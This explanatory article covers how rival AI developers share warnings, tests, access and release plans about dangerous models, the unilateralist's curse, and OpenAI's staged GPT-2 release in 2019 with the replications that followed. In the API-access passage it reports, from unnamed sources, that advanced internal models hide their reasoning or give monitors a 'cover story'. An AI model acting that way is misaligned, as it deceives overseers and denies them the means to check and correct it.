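# How rival AI developers share and discuss dangerous models: private talks, trust and the limits of coordination

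## What rival developers can share about a dangerous model

An AI developer is a company or research group that trains large AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. For each finished model, the developer must decide whether to release it, when, to whom and in what form. AI researchers long took open publication for granted. Since 2019, however, developers have several times finished a model that they thought might do serious harm once others could use it, while competitors had already built an equivalent or were close to doing so. Some developers have responded by talking to those competitors, usually in private, and a few have let competitors use the model.

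Rival developers talk because withholding a dangerous model achieves little if another company releases its own. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed people, so the article is better evidence of the mood inside the two companies than of what the models can do. If the employees are right, though, Anthropic could withhold its model and the public would still be at risk if OpenAI released its own.

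Restraint also gains little time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a November essay that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, that if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company used this argument when it dropped its promise to stop training models past set danger thresholds, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

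The argument is convenient for a company that would rather not stop, but it is weaker than it seems, because a delay of even a few months can help if defenders use it to fix what the model could attack. Still, the situation resembles a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

### Weights, access and release

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, which is why Anthropic gave protecting its weights as one reason for delaying its next training run. Most customers never receive the weights. They use the model through an API, a connection to the developer's servers that the developer can monitor and cut off. Anthropic offers Claude Haiku 5.5 this way.

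In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller versions first and larger ones later so that people can study the risks in between, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. In a restricted release, only chosen organisations get the model, as with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's Project Glasswing used for software security. In the project's first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, by Anthropic's own count in *When AI builds itself*. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers can first give federal agencies confidential access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026).

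None of these arrangements prevents replication, another group's independent construction of a similar model. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues judge in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that OpenAI's release of GPT-3 probably sped up the spread of similar models, because it created publicity, revealed something about the algorithms and encouraged open-source tools. Researchers can try to slow replication with a publication norm, a shared but not legally binding expectation about what to publish and what to withhold. Biology has such a norm, under which a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content after two studies that some thought could help people make bioweapons.

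### What one developer can give another

A developer with a risky model can give a rival a general warning, a test method, a finding about a capability, API access or the weights. Each reveals more about the model than the one before. The developer can also share its intentions, such as a planned release date or a promise to delay.

A developer giving a general warning might say only that "our next model breaks into computers far better than the last one". Even this is risky, because knowing that something is possible is a reason to try it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared a German bomb, confided in colleagues and so set off the British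 bomb project. A rival can check the warning only against its own experience with similar models. It may also take the warning for salesmanship, as Tech Trenches does in *Same Song, New Ticker*, having heard "this song since 2019".

A test method consists of tasks, prompts and scoring rules. Sharing one requires very little trust from the rival, which runs the test on its own model and reads the result. The developer that shares it reveals little about its own model, but a list of dangerous tasks also shows a careless rival what to train for, and a rival that trains on the tasks themselves ruins the test. Members of one industry body agree to use what they receive in evaluations only to find and reduce safety and security risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

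A developer that shares a finding about a capability shows its rival what a particular model has done, and so how far the developer has got. The rival can check the finding only if there is something to inspect. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. A cryptographer can judge such an attack without access to the model, and experts noted that this one requires an impractical amount of computing power, according to an Axios article that also ran as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen is much harder to check, unless the developer shares the details it wants to keep from circulating.

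API access lets the rival ask the model its own questions, while the developer records every request and can end the arrangement at any time. The risk for the developer is that the rival could study its product closely and perhaps train its own model on the answers. The rival can verify only the behaviour of the version on the server during the test, which may differ from the version the developer runs internally. A test that finds no problems may also be misleading. Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or produce a "cover story" for human monitors.

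Sharing the weights would settle most remaining doubts about the model, since the rival could run it without limit, retrain it and remove its safeguards. But the weights are also the developer's product, and it cannot get them back. Wasil and colleagues stress that a developer can later release something it withheld but cannot undo a disclosure.

A planned release date contains no technical detail, yet a company may guard it more closely than a test method because a competitor can use it to time its own launch. The date is competitively sensitive information, meaning that exchanging it between rivals can reduce competition, and antitrust law bears on it. A rival can verify the date only when the day comes. If the plan changes before then, the rival cannot know whether the first date was real. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first large phase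 of training, for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company had seen the November date.

A developer that promises to delay can lose its lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in the present race, and he wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Rivals would notice at once if a developer broke a promise not to release a model, because releases are public, but they would find it far harder to check a promise not to train a model or not to use a finished one internally. Anthropic acknowledges this in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and whoever continues while others pause could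 inherit the lead.

There are partial remedies. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic also disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even the Tech Trenches critic believes something changed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work within each company with access like an employee's.

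### Sharing information, sharing a model, agreeing on a release

Public discussion tends to conflate three acts that bind companies to very different degrees. Sharing information covers warnings, test methods and findings. Sharing a model means giving a rival its weights or API access. Neither commits a company to anything further. A developer can brief a rival fully and release the model the next day, and a rival that has tested a model has no say in what happens to it. The third act is agreeing on a release decision, which requires each company to give up some of its freedom to act. Companies could do this without sharing anything technical, for instance by both undertaking to wait until March. A planned release date is only information, but if one company tells another its date and the other adjusts its own, the result may be hard to tell from an agreement.

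*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in September 2026 that OpenAI had been working with its two main competitors for several weeks. Such work can consist entirely of sharing findings, and the word "agree" in the headline does not mean that the companies had decided when any of them would release a model.

The companies also do not agree that release is theirs to decide. In June 2026 OpenAI argued that democratic governments must determine the rules and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In the same week, Anthropic proposed exploring with others what a credible slowdown or pause would require. By the end of November Amodei was asking Congress to create powers to block training or releases, arguing that only law could ensure that every company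 complied.

### Why the talks are private

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep these conversations private. Attackers may learn of a flaw from a public description before anyone has fixed it, and a detailed account of a model's abilities can reveal trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing depends heavily on trust and its value "erodes quickly" once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It therefore advises against any scheme in which taking part would itself trigger a duty to report to regulators.

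Publicity also has drawbacks. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, critics called their informal agreement a cartel, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's later proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot.

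Because the talks are private, outsiders cannot check what the companies say to one another, and often learn of the talks only when a participant speaks. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, mentioned the joint safety work at a briefing in Washington. The Information reported discussions about a common standards body in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, citing unnamed people familiar with them. Formal publications only partly help. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomes Anthropic's published risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The lack of outside checks is most serious when companies agree to wait, because outsiders cannot tell a joint delay for safety from one that protects profits.

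### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning developers would have a reason to talk before releasing a model. Suppose that ten groups can each release a model that would do more harm than good, and that each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one group releases it is about 65%. In general, with N groups and a chance p of error for each, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

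| Groups able to release | Chance of a harmful release if each errs 10% of the time | If each errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |

Bostrom and colleagues named this effect the unilateralist's curse. When many agents can each take an action alone, the one who most underrates its harm tends to take it. In their model, each agent estimates the action's value with random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four agents goes ahead. The agents in the model are not selfish or biased, but real developers earn money from releases, which probably biases their estimates towards going ahead.

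The formula assumes that the groups err independently and equally often, and neither assumption fits AI developers well. If all ten rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to err together, and if they always do, the risk falls back to 10%. Unequal caution raises the risk. Nine groups that each err 2% of the time produce a harmful release in about 17% of cases, but adding a tenth that errs half the time raises the figure to 58%.

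Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most of his peers with access would presumably have voted against it. Much of what people now call progress began with dissenters like him. A critic takes up this concession in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues could reply that dissenters were useful where institutions were too timid. Commercial AI developers do not seem too timid about releasing products.

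Sharing evidence would reduce the risk, but only partly. If it halved each group's error rate to 5%, ten groups would still produce a harmful release 40% of the time. A binding majority vote would reduce the risk much further. With independent errors of 10%, six or more of the ten groups would be wrong together only about once in 7,000 cases. But a vote is an agreement on a release decision, which brings legal and practical problems, and it works only if the outvoted groups comply. Requiring unanimous consent would create the opposite problem, since the most fearful group could then block a model that was in fact beneficial.

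Each developer can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own, by demanding stronger evidence of benefit the more others could act. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse need not affect agents who allow for their own fallibility. In one worked case from Bostrom and colleagues, an agent acting alone would go ahead on any positive estimate of benefit, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations of the error with two agents and to 1 with four. To set its threshold, a developer must at least guess how many others could release a similar model, and to pool evidence or hold a vote, it must also know who they are.

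## GPT-2 in 2019: OpenAI's private talks with groups that could build the same model

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but declined to publish the full model. It knew that other groups could build the same model, so to slow the spread, it had to find those groups and persuade them to wait.

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a sentence or two for several paragraphs that mostly held together. Given an invented opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a news report that included a biologist from the University of La Paz. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use such a tool to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts. Dario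 Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement. OpenAI published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

That broke with the field's norm of openness. According to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), the field's early leaders created this norm deliberately so that others could evaluate each advance and build on it.

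*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of the episode and draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that staff had played with the model during training and grew more worried as it improved. Some colleagues urged Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. But Cameron also called the decision to withhold the model partly symbolic. He expected progress to speed up, and thought researchers had to start changing their publication norms by 2019 to be ready in five years, when it would matter far more.

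A competitor influenced the timing. In January 2019 Google researchers published a blog post about a related design, Transformer-XL, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that Google was close to the same capability and would release it in the usual way, so they wanted to speak first. According to Cameron, they learned of Google's progress from the public blog post.

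### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, when it published the second version, it began to speak of a staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI gave as grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a small model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this capable |
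| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Monitoring had found useful applications and no attempts at misuse |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's |

The parameters are the model's weights, so their number measures its size. (OpenAI's first posts put the three smaller versions at 117, 345 and 762 million, and it later corrected the counts.)

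The plan worked only if nobody else published a model like the full GPT-2 in the meantime, and training one was not very expensive. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that it would take a month on 80 rented graphics processors, at about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. Buying eight processors instead would bring the cost down to about $20,000 but take ten months. He expected that another organisation would need at least a couple of months. Shevlane later put the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000. Anyone could collect the training text from the public web.

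OpenAI also had no obvious list of people to ask. The papers accepted in 2020 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, came from nearly 500 organisations, and universities produced more than half of the papers. A university department has little power to stop its researchers from publishing, and their careers depend on papers about fashionable subjects. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It aimed only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to talk.

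In May, OpenAI's stated reasons for releasing the next version included how likely others were to replicate the model, and how soon. It said that training something as capable as the 355-million-parameter version was "well within the reach of many actors already". By that reasoning, a group that disliked staged release could end it early by publishing its own model.

### Finding the other groups

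On 20 August, in a follow-up to its announcement, OpenAI reported that it had spoken since February with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It did not name the groups. It said that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, and concluded that coordination was difficult but possible.

According to a footnote, the talks were difficult because they required people to speak candidly about proprietary systems, it was unclear whom to approach inside a given organisation, and there was no recognised procedure for two organisations to discuss their unreleased research.

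These obstacles make each other worse. Before OpenAI could ask a company to hold back a model, it had to learn that the model existed and roughly how good it was, which the company might regard as a trade secret. An engineer who knew might need permission to share this from a manager who had never heard of the model. Without a procedure, neither side knew how the other might use the information, for example by passing it to colleagues working on a competing system.

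Several groups that later published a model never discussed the decision with OpenAI. Researchers at the University of Washington applied to OpenAI for access to GPT-2, but the team from the university and the Allen Institute for AI that built the text generator Grover did not consult the company about releasing Grover. Salesforce researchers consulted a non-profit about their model but did not approach OpenAI's policy team. Two graduate students at Brown University emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice on building a copy, but nobody replied. They did not tell the policy team that they meant to publish the result. OpenAI's announcement had included an address for anyone who wanted to discuss language models, but the students had written to the scientists instead. If someone had passed the email on, OpenAI could have learned of the plan in time to argue about it.

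Contact was easier where both organisations employed people to think about such questions. Shevlane concludes from his interview with Cameron that OpenAI's policy staff were in touch with similar teams elsewhere, such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Such companies also have lawyers and press officers, who tend to worry about a risky release even if the researchers do not.

OpenAI also tried to reach many organisations at once. In early March 2019, staff from OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of which OpenAI is a member, organised a dinner for researchers and corporate managers. The guests discussed whether company labs should check papers for malicious uses during pre-publication review, but they could not agree. A Partnership employee told Shevlane that one guest, a leader at a major industry lab who had recently designed its review process, left keen to look into adding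 the check. By the summer, OpenAI and the Partnership had started a joint project on the questions scientists should ask themselves before publishing.

Many researchers who heard OpenAI's warning and its call for restraint doubted the danger and suspected OpenAI of advertising. AI researchers earn credit by showing something new, so OpenAI was also claiming credit when it said its model was dangerously new. Progress had also been gradual. On a standard test of how well a model predicts Wikipedia text, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 17.5 against a previous record of 18.3. One researcher joked on Twitter that this small gain had apparently made the model dangerous. Academics were already inclined to think that company labs oversold their papers.

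### Why some developers waited

Several companies nevertheless kept to OpenAI's timetable. Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI system, had trained its own version of GPT-2. It strongly supported open-source AI, but announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2. Hugging Face also assumed that OpenAI would publish soon anyway.

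The Israeli company AI21 Labs disagreed with OpenAI about the danger. When it presented its text generator HAIM that summer, it wrote that people were overrating the risk of fake news compared with the benefits of better writing tools, and that it doubted anyone could suppress the technology. It still released only a 345-million-parameter version, out of respect for colleagues who had "thought hard about these issues". This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend, which is that a group more optimistic than its peers should defer to them, even if it would go ahead on its own estimate.

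In August the chip maker NVIDIA described Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. NVIDIA published the code but not the weights. According to Cameron, the company wanted to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings. He gave a similar explanation for Microsoft, which withheld the weights of Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model, in early 2020. Google withheld a chatbot at about the same time, citing safety and bias. Researchers from Facebook and Harvard did not publish a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained for work on detecting machine-written text.

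It is unclear how much of this restraint OpenAI caused. The account of NVIDIA's and Microsoft's motives comes from Cameron, who had spent a year campaigning for this result. Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind the quiet decisions at Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The evidence is firmer for Hugging Face and AI21, because both companies said publicly at the time that they were following OpenAI.

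Neither of them, though, said it waited because it thought a larger model was too dangerous to publish. Fairness, respect for colleagues and fear of bad press were enough reason to wait when the delay was only months and little money was at stake. Hugging Face gave up very little by delaying a model it expected OpenAI to publish soon. A company that would lose most of a year's revenue by waiting would need a stronger reason.

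Companies were also better able than universities to keep to a decision. Their internal reviewers can stop a paper. One European doctoral student imagined an employer telling a researcher on $200,000 a year that following a norm was the least they could do. Shevlane also notes a danger in this power. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked the researcher Timnit Gebru to hold off from publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected it wanted to suppress criticism, and Gebru left Google during the dispute.

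### Why others published

Grover appeared in late May, less than two months after work on it began. Its developers designed it to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. It could write an article to match a given headline and a news site's web address, which made it easier to steer than GPT-2. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, at first held back the largest versions, mainly to avoid upsetting colleagues who thought such models were dangerous. But he told Shevlane, "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it." He argued that researchers needed to study these systems before a hostile government or propagandist built better ones, and he considered the Grover detector an adequate defence for the time being. He sent the full weights to researchers who asked for them by email, after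 looking up their names on Google. The team also published its training code, which OpenAI had not done. In September it released the largest Grover model to everyone because other large models were public by then.

The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a full-size model online under the name OpenGPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI had reported that nobody had published one. On most tests it scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second largest. In their blog post, *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, they argued that if two students could do this, a determined attacker could as well, and that staged release only ensured that the attacker had the model before everyone else.

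Salesforce followed in September with CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Users could choose the style of its text, such as that of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories, which made it somewhat easier to control than GPT-2. Critics of OpenAI had said that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be of much use to a propagandist. In a long justification of the release, the Salesforce team argued that other scientists needed the model to check the results and work on defences, and that voluntary moratoriums by scientists were not an adequate way to govern misuse. The team also asked users not to promote violence, hatred or division with the model, but admitted that this request had no legal force.

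These groups only partly fit the unilateralist's curse. In its simple version, someone publishes because of a random error in judging the harm. The teams that built Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL had thought about the harm and reached a different conclusion, so another look at the same evidence might not have changed their minds. They may also have been right. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

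By then larger models were already public. OpenAI said it was completing the release as planned so that others could study a full example of the process. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision. Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed malicious users' ability to download something like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months. That is longer than the couple of months Howard had thought the minimum, but the delay ended because others published similar models, not because OpenAI had finished studying the risks.

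### Google's free computing

Google sponsored Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL, which were all trained on its cloud computing service. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who decided against publishing his own copy of GPT-2, used the same service. A Google programme gave researchers free use of TPUs, chips it designed for machine learning. Gokaslan and Cohen applied through the programme's website without success, then found someone at their university who knew the person in charge.

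Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google stood to gain if the first public code for a model like GPT-2 ran on its TPUs. Engineers must adapt the code for training a large model to a particular kind of chip, so people who wanted to build on that code would find it easiest to rent TPUs from Google. For a time, he said, it was much simpler to train such a model on Google's chips than on NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's Megatron code then made the same work easier on its own processors. Gokaslan thought a high-school student with that code and enough money could train such a model. NVIDIA therefore lost little by withholding the weights of its own models, because it sells chips and benefits when other people train large models.

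This explanation comes from a student who received the computing time. Shevlane finds it persuasive but reports no account from the Google team. It fits one detail from Gokaslan, who says the team was happy to help but asked the students to publish quietly because it did not want newspapers to report that Google was handing out dangerous computing power.

The students used about $500,000 worth of computing. They trained ten models, changing the method a little each time, and the first was the best. Their blog post originally gave the $500,000 figure, but they removed it as misleading after a reader asked who had half a million dollars to spare. Gokaslan believed that someone who skipped the experiments and was willing to wait more than a month could have trained a comparable model for less than $10,000. If he was right, far more people could have built a model like GPT-2 than OpenAI could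 have contacted privately.

Google's role also shows why it was hard to know whom to contact. In January 2020, one group of Google researchers decided not to release a chatbot, but another part of the company had spent the previous year giving away the means to copy GPT-2. A promise to OpenAI from those researchers would not have covered the other part of the company.

### Research partners and the case against withholding

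OpenAI did let some outsiders study the unreleased versions. It chose four academic partners:

- Cornell University studied how readily people believe text written by the model.
- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use it.
- The University of Oregon tested it for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise its writing after someone had trained it further on a special subject.

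The partners signed a non-commercial legal agreement that limited their use of the model to the agreed project and forbade them to pass it on. Some received the model itself, and others could only request text from it through a secure interface. In August OpenAI published the agreement so that other organisations could use it to share models. OpenAI had also invited industry labs, but none of the four partners it named was a competitor.

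Their results influenced the later releases. The Cornell researchers found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later survey, readers rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. The Middlebury researchers showed that with further training GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI published the full model even though this finding was a reason to withhold it.

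Four partners were very few for a field of thousands, and many researchers resented having to wait. Some complained that journalists had been able to try GPT-2 before scientists could. Their main objection was that withholding the model hindered defence against misuse. Cohen said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that nothing then available was better at spotting machine-written text than the models that wrote it. He argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Howard had made a similar case in February. He thought the most likely attacker was a foreign government, which could easily spend $100,000 on a copy, while the people best placed to expose its propaganda could not afford one. But he also saw the value of a warning period, and he did not say whether OpenAI should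 publish.

The defensive argument holds only if access to a model helps people who want to detect its output more than people who want to misuse it. Shevlane doubts that this is generally true. A researcher he calls Samwell remarked that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Zellers conceded that even a good detector for machine-written text is useful only if websites run it and readers care about the result. The detectors of 2019 were also not accurate enough. OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full GPT-2 about 95% of the time, but the company thought a system in everyday use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

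One drawback of withholding GPT-2 is easier to establish. OpenAI's limits on access led two groups of researchers to build the kind of model that it hoped nobody would publish. Researchers at the University of Washington applied to study GPT-2 and learned that they could use only the second- or third-largest version, through a demonstration page. They would not get the weights, and they could not change how the model selected each word from its list of probable ones, which a real propagandist would change to avoid detection. So they built their own model, Grover. Gokaslan and Cohen had also set out to study GPT-2, and they copied it when they could not get access. OpenAI might have prevented some of the replications by offering the partnership agreement to more research groups, on better terms, but its small staff would have had to vet and supervise every group.

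Opinions of the staged release were mixed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that it was not especially useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, approved of the gradual release but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need many historical examples of how to handle risky research and that OpenAI was creating one.

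In 2020 OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, its next and much larger model, offering access through an API and keeping the weights to itself. Shevlane judged that this brought in outside researchers more easily than the GPT-2 partnerships had. GPT-3 took at least ten times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, so most students and many university labs could not have reproduced it. A large company could still train a similar model, and OpenAI had no say in how that company used it.

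## The student who decided not to release his GPT-2 copy, and the argument from future risk

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI had by then released only the two smallest versions. Leahy talked to OpenAI's staff without being persuaded, but a later conversation with a researcher from another organisation changed his mind. On 13 June he said he would keep the model to himself. The researcher's argument was about whether developers of far more powerful future models would feel free to take their time, and had little to do with GPT-2 itself.

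### How Leahy built his copy

Leahy had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. In his technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the project took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. He had never used Google's TPU chips or worked with a model of GPT-2's type. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need", and that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the rest.

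Computing power was harder to get. Google had given him free use of some TPUs through its research programme, though he did not at first tell the programme about his project. The chips had too little memory, and he had more or less given up when the team behind the programme emailed to ask for feedback. He answered in detail, and when they asked what he was working on, he said he was trying to make GPT-2 but would need a full pod, a large cluster of linked TPUs. To his surprise, they offered him one. He trained his model on it for about a week, and estimated that all the free computing was worth around $43,000. After he wrote about the project, Google gave him more.

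Leahy had once admired OpenAI, but he took its secrecy for corporate greed. He distrusted authority and called himself a "curious hacker". He thought OpenAI's warnings would put established researchers off copying the model, but they made the project more attractive to him: "It was much cooler to do something scary, you know?" He also argued for publishing in a second post of about 11,000 words on 6 June. Among other things, he wrote that releasing the model could push people to deal better with misinformation online. He opened the post by asking for counterarguments and promising to change course if he was wrong.

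He held back only part of his work until July. That same day he put online his code, instructions for building the dataset and two smaller models. One of these models was slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released, so he was already a little ahead of OpenAI's timetable.

### The calls with OpenAI and Buck Shlegeris

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published the posts. The posts drew responses from far outside AI research, including cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish pregnancy website that objected. Leahy thought most respondents wanted him to release the model.

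By the next day Leahy was on a Skype call with Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and two of GPT-2's creators. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI's announcement had, and gave the example of Russia's disinformation campaign on social media during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried about the harm and with a better opinion of people he had imagined as a faceless corporation, but he still intended to publish his copy.

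Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that studies how to build a superintelligent AI safely. Leahy greatly admired MIRI's work. Shlegeris granted that publishing the model would do little direct harm. He thought that making it easier to produce "babbling text" mattered little compared with the risks of much more powerful systems. He worried that their developers would rush to deploy them before making them safe. He saw OpenAI's staged release as an early step towards a norm of caution, and thought Leahy was about to undermine it.

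Leahy told Shevlane that he agreed completely and at once. He saw a small chance that GPT-2 would become a textbook case of how AI researchers set norms, and he did not want to be famous as the first person to break one. A week after his announcement, Leahy published *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, explaining his decision. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2.

Clark had tried to change Leahy's estimate of the harm GPT-2 could do. Leahy raised his estimate, but he could still believe that publishing was worth it. Shlegeris's argument did not depend on changing that estimate.

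### The argument for setting norms early

With the points Leahy added when he explained his decision, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone may later build a truly dangerous AI model, which would threaten everyone, including the developers competing to build it.
2. Its developer will need time to make it safe, and is less likely to take that time if waiting brings ridicule or lets a rival get ahead.
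3. Norms take time to form, so researchers must establish them before the dangerous model exists.
4. Researchers learn norms from how their colleagues treat real cases. If they mock or undercut a developer that waits, they teach others to rush.
5. Researchers should therefore respect a rival's safety concern now, even when they think it mistaken.

The hardest part of the norm for rivals is respecting another developer's caution "even when they think it mistaken." Without that requirement the norm would do little, because a cautious developer would first have to convince every competitor that its model was dangerous, and the least worried competitor could still publish. The unilateralist's curse gives a developer reason to doubt its own optimism, but Shlegeris's argument applies even if that optimism is correct.

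The idea was not new in 2019, and Leahy could have found it in OpenAI's own announcement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had wanted to use GPT-2 to start a discussion of publication norms. People in AI policy had largely welcomed the attempt, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The argument may have sounded different coming from Leahy, who had no product to protect and admitted that the model was fairly harmless.

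Some evidence supports the premise that norms form slowly. CSET observed that AI researchers did not agree on firm publication norms in 2019. The law professor Rebecca Crootof wrote in the Lawfare article *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that researchers in nuclear science, the life sciences and cryptography had long been working on their own norms. But fields can also act after a scare. The biology journals agreed to screen papers only after two worrying studies had appeared. Shlegeris's argument is strongest if the first truly dangerous AI model could do irreversible damage, because researchers would then have no chance to learn from it.

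The argument also assumes that habits formed over GPT-2 would last when much more money is at stake. This is its weakest point, because neither Leahy nor the companies that waited in 2019 had much to lose.

### How little the restraint cost

Leahy's copy turned out to be poor. He had used as much hardware as OpenAI, and code as close to the paper as he could make it, and assumed that the result would be as good. In his *Addendum* (2019), published with the reversal, he admitted that he had let training and test data mix and had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. With OpenAI's help he obtained proper results:

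| Test of text prediction (lower is better) | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, thought that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had trained the model on too little text. Zellers said Leahy could have had far better results with another month and more money.

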